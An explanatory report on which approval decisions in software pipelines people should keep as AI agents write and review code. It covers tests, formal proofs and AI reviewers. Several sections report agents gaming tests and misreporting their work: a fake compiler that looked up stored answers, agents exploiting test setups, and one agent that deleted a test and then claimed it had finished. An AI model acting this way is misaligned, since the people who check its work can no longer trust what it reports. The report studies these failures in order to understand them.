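# Human oversight in automated testing and approval: which decisions people should keep, and the risks of full automation

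## What is an approval pipeline, and what do people do in it?

An approval pipeline is the series of steps, automated or human, that a change or product must pass before release. Software companies send almost every code change through one. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and AI models also use pipelines, which are usually slower and involve more paperwork. Some steps only produce information, such as a test result, while others are approval gates, where work stops until a person or a program allows it to continue. Programs already run most of the tests, but how many of the gates still need a person is an open question.

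### One change, from request to release

A hypothetical payments service pays refunds of up to $50 automatically, and a member of staff reviews anything larger. The head of customer support wants to raise the automatic limit to $200, because customers with larger claims wait for days and complain.

A program can do much of the groundwork for such a request by counting last year's refunds between $50 and $200 and estimating how many were fraudulent. Managers have to decide whether faster refunds are worth some extra fraud, because that is a judgement about the company's priorities.

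Someone then writes the specification, which states what the product should do and is the standard for later steps. A language model can draft it in seconds and list cases that the draft leaves open. People have to settle those cases by working out what the support head's wish implies for situations she never considered. An important one is whether the limit applies to each refund or to each customer per day. If nobody raises this question and the specification sets a limit of $200 per refund, a fraudster with ten orders can collect $2,000 without any staff member looking.

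A coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software and runs commands by itself, does the programming. It finds the old limit, replaces it, corrects the message customers see, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for review before it is added to the existing code. The engineer in charge may have typed two sentences of instruction. This step requires technical judgement, but not much for a change this small.

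Automated tests run next. One submits a refund of $199, which the service should pay at once, and another submits $201, which it should hold for staff, and both tests pass. No person does anything while the tests run. An engineer or the agent used judgement earlier, when choosing what to test. These tests are a form of verification, which means checking that a product meets its specification. They cannot reveal the missing daily cap, because the specification does not contain one. Finding that gap requires validation, which means checking that the specification, and the product built to it, serve the real need.

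The gap is most likely to be found in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which one or more colleagues read the change, comment on particular lines, wait for the author to revise it, and then accept or reject it. Code review grew out of code inspection, a heavier practice with structured meetings and a moderator. An AI reviewer can take part, and might notice that a forgotten file still contains the old $50 limit. A human reviewer who knows the business may ask whether $200 per refund is what the company wanted. Reviewers seem to be moving towards that sort of question. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at one large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered the question about this shift, 71% said their reviewing had moved towards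 higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed.

At the approval gate, a person with the necessary authority, such as the head of payments risk, decides whether to release the change. A program can gather the test results and the reviewer's comments for her, and stop the process if any are missing. She judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the change has passed every check. This means deciding how much loss the company can tolerate and considering who would bear it. Under separation of duties, whoever makes a change may not approve it, so the engineer who instructed the agent cannot sign. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026), a proposal for banks and other regulated firms, extends this rule to machines by barring an agent from approving the deployment of its own code.

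The software then releases the new limit in stages, to 1% of customers on Monday, 10% on Wednesday and everyone a week later, provided that total refunds stay within a range an engineer has set. Up to the approval gate, a human was in the loop, meaning that nothing proceeded until a person decided. During the staged release, a human is on the loop, meaning that the software widens the release by itself unless an engineer decides to intervene.

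Monitoring continues after that. Software counts refunds by the hour, raises an alarm when the figures leave their normal range, and may restore the old limit without human approval. Interpreting the alarm is harder, because a jump in refunds could mean fraud or a bad batch of kettles from one merchant. Restoring the old limit takes seconds, but it does not recover money the service has already paid out.

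Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets a standard. It is separate from the daily approval of changes. An outside assessor might certify once a year that the service handles card data securely. She would probably never see the change to the refund limit, and her certificate would not cover it.

### Checking, authorising and answering

People in a pipeline do three different jobs that are all called "approval". Checking the work means finding out something about it, as when the reviewer reads the refund change and spots the missing cap. Authorising the release means having the power to allow or block it, which the head of payments risk has even if she cannot read code. Answering for the result means taking the consequences if it goes wrong, which may mean explaining the losses to the board or a regulator, compensating customers, or losing a job.

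Everyday tools blur these roles. In many software teams, a reviewer presses a single button that both records a check and lets the change through. One developer told Newman and colleagues that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". A person can also appear to authorise a change while only commenting on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes advisory review, in which a change can still run after a reviewer records a rejection, from an effective gate, in which the system enforces the reviewer's decision. Jarmak would assign responsibility only where a person has control. If the payments service's software released a change despite the risk head's refusal, blaming her for the fraud would make little sense.

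A program can check a change, and a company can configure it to authorise one, but responsibility for the change does not pass to the program in the same way. Kang writes that a regulated firm remains responsible for the code it runs, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Within the firm, though, responsibility can shift from one person to another. Of the developers whom Newman and colleagues asked, 49% said that they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify their own change, while 26% said less often. Some interviewees felt that responsibility had shifted from authors to reviewers. One said they did not run an AI reviewer on a colleague's pull request because whoever starts the tool becomes responsible for verifying everything it produces.

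### How to describe a gate's performance

A check's catch rate is the share of harmful items it stops, and its miss rate is the share it lets through. If twenty harmful changes reach the payments service's reviewers in a year and they stop twelve, their catch rate is 60% and their miss rate is 40%. A false block is a harmless item that the check stops. For example, if the risk head still rejects the change after the engineer adds the daily cap, customers keep waiting for their money, and nobody records the harm. A check that stopped everything would have a perfect catch rate, so the catch rate is of little use unless you also count false blocks.

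Most companies do not know their catch rate, because a harmful change that gets through review looks like any other until something breaks. One way to measure it is to use seeded faults, which are known defects placed among real items to test whether reviewers catch them. The payments service could submit a change that sets the limit at $2,000 instead of $200 and check which reviewers notice.

Two human tendencies can lower the rate. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough independent checking. For example, the reviewer sees that every test has passed, reads an AI summary that lists no problems, and never thinks about the daily cap. Habituation is the decline in attention from repeating the same approval many times, so the refund change gets less attention as the fortieth change of the day than as the first. An approver who tires of such requests may grant a standing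 permission, which approves a whole class of later actions in advance. If that permission were "The agent may adjust any limit below $500", no person would see the refund change.

### More code, the same number of readers

A single refund limit is easy to handle, but large volumes are difficult. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported higher figures from Anthropic's amended stock-market filing in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Claude wrote over 90% of contributions in September, and each engineer's daily output of code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

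Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, likewise cautions that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. But a reviewer still has to read all of the code, including the padding.

Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, submitted 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next, all written by AI. A colleague who spent 15 minutes reviewing each of the 27 would need six and three-quarter hours, close to a full working day.

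The share of new code that AI writes varies by company. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) reports that developers across more than 500 organisations the analytics firm follows put the share at roughly 30% in the first quarter of the year, by their own estimate.

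AI tools strain code review even at ordinary firms. The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, the economists could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet done so. Coding productivity rose after adoption, but this did not fully translate into more finished software. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites an earlier, cruder comparison that points the same way. In 2025 data from Faros AI on over 10,000 developers, teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, while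 review time rose by 91%. That comparison alone would not settle much, because teams that take up AI eagerly may differ from others in many respects.

In the survey of reviewers by Newman and colleagues, 56% said that keeping up with the volume and pace of review had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. About 82% of respondents had tried reviewing with AI, and most of those asked thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet the people who used it found keeping up slightly harder than those who did not. This may be only because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use AI.

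### The dispute over human gates

Organizations have responded in opposite ways. Newman and colleagues describe agent-run software "factories" at OpenAI and the software company StrongDM, where people do little or none of the work. StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a widely used operating system, require human review of every pull request, both for security and so that a human is responsible.

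The argument for removing people starts with how hurried reviewers behave. One of the developers interviewed said that many colleagues rubber-stamp changes. Such reviews add delay and catch little, and they may do harm if authors take less care because they expect someone else to check. Kang argues that if every piece of AI-written code waits for a person to read it at the traditional speed, the wait cancels out everything the agents gained.

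Defenders of human gates reply that a person may be the last safeguard against a change that is correct on paper but wrong in use, like the refund limit without its daily cap. A developer in the Newman study described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. Recognising that fault took knowledge of the product. But the team noticed it only after the change had gone in, so any review it received had failed to stop it, and the case supports the critics too. Review also has a benefit that catch rates don't measure, because many engineers learn what is happening in their own product by doing it. One interviewee was reluctant to hand the task to an agent for that reason.

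Kang would sort changes by their consequences rather than have people review everything or nothing. For a new credit-approval threshold, a person approves the plan before the agent writes any code and then approves the deployment. For a redesigned transfer screen in a banking app, the agent writes and tests alone and a person approves only the deployment. Kang calls this second arrangement "human-over-the-loop", although nothing reaches customers until a person approves it. An extra field in an internal log goes out with no human approval, and software monitors it afterwards. The refund limit affects customers directly, so under these rules a person would have to approve at least its deployment. If the regulator counted refunds among the money transfers that require human involvement, a person would also have to approve the plan before the agent began.

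## What can automated checks prove, and what do they miss?

Automated checks range from tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, through static analysis, which examines the code without running it, to formal proof, which covers every input. Passing each kind of check establishes more than passing the one before, and usually takes more work. All three are forms of verification, so even a proof only compares the product with what somebody has already written down.

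### What a pass establishes

When a test submits a $199 refund and the payments service pays it immediately, the pass shows that this version of the program handled that input correctly on that occasion. Engineers infer that the program will also work for other inputs and on other occasions. That inference is usually sensible, since code that works for $199 will probably work for $198, but it is wrong if the program mishandles a small range of inputs that no test covers.

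Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* how easily a faulty program can pass its tests. If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs and a tester draws k inputs at random, the program passes every test with probability (1 − ε)^k. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 therefore has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Good engineers do better than chance by testing inputs likely to cause failures, such as amounts just above and below a limit, but this only helps with problems they have thought of. A standard search routine in the Java programming language contained a fault for nearly a decade, and nobody had tested it on a list long enough to reveal it. The routine added two positions in the list before halving the sum, and in a very long list the sum exceeded the largest number the program could store.

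AI agents increasingly write the tests as well as the code, and an agent that misreads the specification may make the same mistake in both. Agents are also worse at writing tests than you would expect from their coding scores. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), where agents write test suites from specifications, the best of six models scored 55.5% on the main measure.

Static analysis looks for a defined kind of fault along every path through the code, including paths that no test has taken. In cryptography, for example, a program can leak a secret key if its running time depends on the key. Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* describes an analysis that forbids any division, comparison, branch or memory lookup that depends on a secret value. While verifying their own code, Bhargavan's team found a leak of this kind, caused by a division, in several widely used encryption programs.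 Passing the analysis rules out such leaks in the source code, but the compiler, which translates that code into machine instructions, can still introduce one, and so can the processor. The analysis also does not check whether the program encrypts correctly.

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A static analyser must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms, or leave some programs undecided. The timing analysis errs towards false alarms, since it rejects a division by a secret value even where the division would do no harm. Designers of analysers for everyday use often accept some missed faults, because programmers stop reading the warnings when a tool gives too many.

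Formal proof avoids the limit in Rice's theorem because the checker doesn't have to work out by itself whether the program is correct. Someone writes the specification in mathematical language and supplies an argument that the program meets it, and the checker only confirms that each step follows. A pass establishes that the program meets the specification for every input the specification covers, provided the checker and everything it depends on work properly. The payments company could prove that its service pays every refund up to $200 immediately and holds every larger one, but the service would still lack the daily cap.

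Proving code correct used to take too much work for most software. In an experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code for 189 small tasks in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The model proved its code correct for 29 tasks. For another 113, the code passed its tests, but the model found neither a proof nor a counterexample in 50 attempts at each. Most of that code may well have been correct, as the model found no counterexample for any task. The work required has fallen quickly since then. Anthropic has used Claude to produce a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

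### Code that passes the tests and fails review

The most direct measurement of what tests miss comes from a March 2026 METR study. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models) of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model reads a description and changes the code, and then an automated grader runs tests the model has not seen.

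METR tested whether the people who run those projects would accept the changes that the grader accepts. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models, the oldest released in mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. For the main analysis, METR gave the maintainers only changes that had passed the grader, and counted those that had failed as rejections.

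Reviewers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's score, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

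The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing changes. Some changes did not solve the problem or contained bugs, some solved it but broke code elsewhere in the project, and some had poor code quality, which includes verbose code and code that doesn't follow the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught only the first two kinds of fault. The tests were designed to check whether code works, so a clumsy change that works correctly passes them, even though the maintainers will have to maintain it for years. As models improved, more changes passed the grader and then failed on quality alone, as happened with Claude Opus 4.

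The 68% baseline also means that maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, so a human reviewer's rejection is weak evidence that a change was defective. Many of these rejections seem to have been over small remaining fixes, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. How strict each reviewer is may also matter. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, which had a single reviewer.

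METR qualifies its result. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated tools they normally use, on old problems whose human solutions they may have recognised. All five models are now well behind the best available, so the current size of the gap is unknown. The study does establish that a team should not read a test score as the share of changes it could safely merge.

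### Tests that reject correct work

Tests also sometimes fail code that meets the specification, which in a pipeline is a false block. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark that METR used. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the description, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in it.

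One task was to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original developer had solved this with a function named "get_annotation", and the tests begin by loading a function of that name. The name isn't in the task description, so a programmer who solved the problem perfectly but named the function differently would fail.

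OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. METR found fewer wrongful failures. It showed maintainers some changes that the grader had rejected, covering 27 problems, and the grader had rejected valid work on only one. METR's sample was small, was not random, and came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, so the OpenAI audit is the stronger evidence on this point.

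In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two.

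The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in this benchmark. If 30% were broken, then at least a tenth of all the tasks were both broken and passed. Some of these had tests that an incomplete solution could pass, another fault the audit found. A model can also pass a task from memory. In its earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's published release notes.

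OpenAI attributes many of the faults to how the tests were written. Developers wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them as a general standard for solving the problem. Most companies' tests are written the same way. They work well enough when the person reading a failure can ask whether the test or the code is wrong, but an agent told to make the tests pass has less reason to check.

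### Code written for the test

Reward hacking means satisfying a measure of success without achieving its purpose. It can happen without ill intent, because developers train a coding agent, or select among its attempts, according to how many tests pass. Anything the tests leave out doesn't affect the score, so if a shortcut passes more tests than honest work, training or selection favours the shortcut.

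*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents 30 programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The agents could see and run the first set, which checked each feature separately. The hidden set combined the same features, as a real user would, but tested only what the specification required, so a program that met the specification would pass both.

One task was to build a compiler for the C programming language. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run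 discarded the genuine compiler because its visible score was lower, and a manager who saw only those scores would have made the same choice.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked alone but failed together. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues also count this as reward hacking, though they accept that it is not deliberate. "Unfinished work that the tests did not expose" would be a fairer description. The distinction hardly matters to the person approving the work, who sees a passing report either way. The worst gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size was only a rough predictor.

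Better tests helped in some cases. Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, it widened the gap by 25 points, as the agent struggled to meet more demands at once.

These agents used models from early 2026 or before. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included somewhat newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in tests where agents worked for hours on large projects. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, the agent tried to exploit the test or its surroundings. Such behaviour seems rarer in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2%. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then announced that it had finished converting the whole set. The newest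 models from OpenAI and Anthropic may be better still. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that they are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

An agent may also cheat because it has no acceptable way to fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the specification and instructed agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass only by breaking that instruction. GPT-5 did so in 54% of the harder tasks. When agents were given the option to stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in all the models tested, but it also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. These models are all old, but the option to stop and flag a task is easy to add and can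 be tried with any model. When a test contradicts the specification, someone has to decide what the product should do, so the agent needs a person to ask.

### Where the proofs stop

A table of stored answers cannot satisfy a theorem about every possible C program, so requiring a proof prevents this shortcut. Three cases from 2026 show where errors can remain despite a proof.

The first is lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression software that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct without human help. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent try to break what remained.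 The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to make it crash. In about 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered.

One bug was in the component that opens archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive includes a record of the size of its contents, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the figure against the actual file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could then write far more data than the reserved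 space could hold. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this fault, and every proof about a Lean program had relied on the assumption that the runtime worked.

This result is impressive, at least for the proved code. Compression software written in older languages has had memory errors for decades, and a determined search found none in the proved code.

The second case is more troubling because the reported errors were in the specification. Cryspen maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library that includes ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports three errors in the material behind Cryspen's proofs, one of which anyone can check by hand. In one step, the standard calls for multiplying a number by 3,329, dividing the result by a power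 of two, and rounding to the nearest whole number. Programmers round by adding half the divisor before they divide. The specification instead added 1,664, half of 3,329, which belongs in a neighbouring formula that divides by 3,329. For an input of zero and a divisor of two, the specification gives 832 instead of zero.

Another formula in the specification left out a conversion step, so it added numbers in two incompatible forms. The third error was in a proof, which falsely stated that values as large as 4,095 would fit in a single binary digit. The code that users run was correct in all three places. A full check of the proofs should have exposed the errors, since nobody can validly prove that correct code matches an incorrect specification. But under Cryspen's default settings, the checker accepted the proofs for these modules without examining them, while Cryspen's documentation listed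 the modules as verified.

Cryspen's published reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), answers earlier reports and predates these three findings. Bhargavan argues that a proof covers only the modules that have been verified, that Cryspen documents which ones those are, and that everything else needs ordinary testing and review. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. That remains defensible if "code" means the program users run, but much less so if it includes the specification. He also wrote that every change to the company's repositories must pass verification again before it is merged. Symbolic Software searched the libcrux repository and found no script that switched on the full check, which conflicts with his account for the modules in question.

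Symbolic Software sells security audits and was publicly quarreling with Cryspen, so its comments on Cryspen's motives deserve some caution. Its technical claims, however, are specific enough for others to test, and Bhargavan's own experience makes them plausible. In nine years of work on an earlier verified library, he and his colleagues twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found faults in the small amount of unverified code around the proved part.

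The same pattern appears in libcrux. In *Verification Theatre*, a paper from Symbolic Software, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi also finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and attributes the differences between the projects to how carefully each one reruns its proofs and documents their limits.

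In the third case, the security firm Trail of Bits found a fault in how the proof checker Lean cuts a piece out of a string of text. In Lean's mathematical definition, a piece taken from a position far beyond the end of the string is empty, but the compiled version of the same function returned the whole string. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how to combine the two answers into a proof that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the firm could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean marked the proof as correct.

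The false proof used a Lean feature that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom, a statement taken as true without proof. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, was not at fault. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and here the list contained the three standard ones and a fourth from this feature. Anyone who read the list would have seen that the proof also relied on the compiler. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

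A proof's list of axioms covers only what the proof assumes. Reading it would not have exposed the memory bug found in the lean-zip experiment, because that bug affected how compiled programs run.

### What a person still has to settle

Someone has to decide whether the specification is right. A program can often detect that code and specification disagree, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. In libcrux the specification was wrong and the code was right, while in SpecBench's compiler task the code was wrong and the specification was right. For ML-KEM, a reviewer can check the published standard. The refund service has no such document, so the reviewer has to ask the people who wanted the change.

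Formal proof reduces how much people have to review. To rely on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a person can leave its 13 million lines to the checker and read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. A company whose engineers can no longer read all their code might still be able to read all its specifications. They can also test a specification by working through a few cases with known answers. For example, decompressing zero would have exposed the rounding error in libcrux.

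Checking whether a specification is complete is harder, because an omission leaves nothing to compare. The lean-zip theorem about recovering the original data would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged. A tool can list the components that have no proofs, and that list would have included lean-zip's archive reader. Whether the missing proof matters depends on who will use the program. If it opens files from strangers, an attacker will reach the archive reader first.

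AI can take over much of the search for gaps. An AI agent found both lean-zip bugs, and Trail of Bits was experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review when it came across the Lean fault. An agent could probably also point out that the refund limit has no daily cap, which would remove one argument for having people read the code. The company's managers would still have to decide whether they want a cap. A company could therefore automate code review while keeping people in charge of the specification.

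Anyone who relies on a verified program still trusts some things without proof, including the compiler, the runtime, the axioms and any proof that the checker skipped. Software can list most of these, and can block a release when an unapproved axiom appears or someone has switched off a check. A person with authority over the release has to approve the list first, because everything on it is part of the residual risk. In the libcrux case, that person would have needed a list generated from the build settings, because the documentation was wrong about what had been left unproved.

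## Can AI reviewers replace human reviewers?

Once people have settled the specification, AI agents could in principle review the code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that for most changes they should. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for useful comments. Monperrus thinks companies get little in return. He cites Microsoft studies in which reviewers mostly commented on style, small improvements and intent, and rarely caught deep errors of logic. AI-written code is harder to review because it tends to look plausible even where it is wrong, and he thinks reviewers end up rubber-stamping it.

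An agent can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function, and it can write and test a fix as well as describe the problem. It works equally carefully at any hour. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. He reports no new experiment. Much of his evidence that agents are capable enough comes from SWE-bench, which measures how well they write code rather than review it, and METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the benchmark's tests.

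Seemann (2026), who at first wondered how anyone could know that unread code is correct, concedes in *Releasing AI-generated software* that human readers never caught every fault either. He concludes that a process without them only has to do better than the old one. He sees no inherent barrier to that, though he does not think anyone has achieved it yet. He also distinguishes errors that a company can put right, such as a wrong discount, from those it can't, such as a lethal dose of radiation. A lower defect rate would not settle who is liable for the errors that can't be put right.

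### How StrongDM builds software without reading it

StrongDM, which makes security software for managing users' permissions across connected services, has gone further than Monperrus proposes. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes its method. McCarthy, the company's co-founder and technology chief, started a three-person team in July 2025 to see how far it could get without writing any code by hand.

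At StrongDM, people begin by writing a specification and a set of scenarios. Each scenario describes something a user wants to do from start to finish, such as getting access to the finance team's documents on a first day at work. Coding agents then write, run and revise the program, and nobody reads the code. The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts to pass them, such as writing code that just returned "true". StrongDM therefore often stores the scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents can't rewrite them or tailor the program to them.

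StrongDM's product must work with outside services such as Slack, Google Drive and the log-in manager Okta. Those services limit how often a program may call them, and some failures would be dangerous to provoke on a live system, so StrongDM tests against simulated copies of six services. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the team gave coding agents the public documentation for each service's programming interface and had them build an imitation. Simulated users can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies.

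A language model judges the results. Much of StrongDM's software contains AI and behaves differently from run to run, so the team estimates "satisfaction", the share of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user, instead of using a simple pass or fail. The agents keep revising the program without human review.

The method is expensive. McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. Willison says this comes to $20,000 a month and that the approach would interest him far less at that price.

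McCarthy's account gives no defect rate and no comparison with reviewed code, so it shows that a company can work this way but not how safely. The satisfaction score could also hide a rare disaster. If one run in 10,000 gave a stranger access to the payroll, the score could still be 99.99%. An agent that misreads Slack's documentation while building the simulated Slack may also make the same mistake while building the product, and the error would then go unnoticed until a customer connected the real Slack. Jay Taylor, who created the simulated services, reduced that risk by testing them with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to communicate with the real services.

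### Martin stops reading his agents' code

Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming manual *Clean Code*, reached a similar position working alone. On 23 July 2026, in a post that Seemann quotes, he wrote that he no longer read any of his agents' code, because that was the only way to benefit from their speed. Instead, he surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints", including unit tests, quality metrics and mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to the code to see whether the tests detect them. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes his comparison with a compiler, whose output programmers don't review either. But a compiler translates an exact program by fixed rules, while an agent has to interpret a loosely worded request and can leave out a requirement, such as the daily cap in a refund limit.

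Three weeks earlier, Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, had posted that he does read the code. Huxiu's *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* (2026) recounts the argument that followed. The engineer Cindy Sridharan argued that people who don't know how their code works can't debug it, and so can't claim to control it. AI reviewers may reduce the number of failures, but when one occurs, a team that has never read its code still has to learn it in a hurry or trust an agent to repair it.

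*Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) collects Martin's posts from August, when he had agents diagnose problems, fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit found. Martin still read the audits, and he advised reading them very carefully, especially the parts about gaps and work not done. He also noticed that an agent's first audit often finds things to fix, while the same model "almost always passes the second audit". The repairs may have worked, or the auditor may have been unable to detect the remaining faults. Planting a known fault before the second audit would help to distinguish these explanations.

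By September, Martin had changed his practice again. He was relaxing the set of constraints he called his harness, even though his confidence in July had rested on it, but he was not going back to reading code. He wrote that agents had become so much better that "the need for my harness was obviated" (quoted in Fowler, 2026, *Fragments*). Fowler found Martin's posts frustratingly short of detail, and they are one experienced programmer's impressions, not a measurement.

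Monperrus and Martin treat human speed as the problem. Steve Yegge, who runs a software factory for his online video game, concluded the opposite in November. Only about a dozen people work with the factory, but he found that everything starts to break unless the AI keeps to a human pace. Fowler sees a case for limiting agents to a speed that people can govern, and raising the limit as people get better at governing. On that view, a long review queue is a reason to slow the agents down.

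### Why a second reviewer may add little

When an AI replaces a human reviewer, a language model is often checking another model's work or its own. The review adds less if the reviewer misses the same faults as the other checks.

Suppose that two checkers each miss a share m of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss m × m. The correlation r describes how far they tend to miss the same faults, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. For events that either happen or don't, r is the excess of joint misses over m², divided by m(1 − m). Rearranging gives the share that both miss:

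m² + r·m(1 − m)

If each checker misses 10% of faults (m = 10%), two independent checkers together miss 1%. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, they miss 5.5% together, so a company that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate its risk more than fivefold. At r = 1 they miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing.

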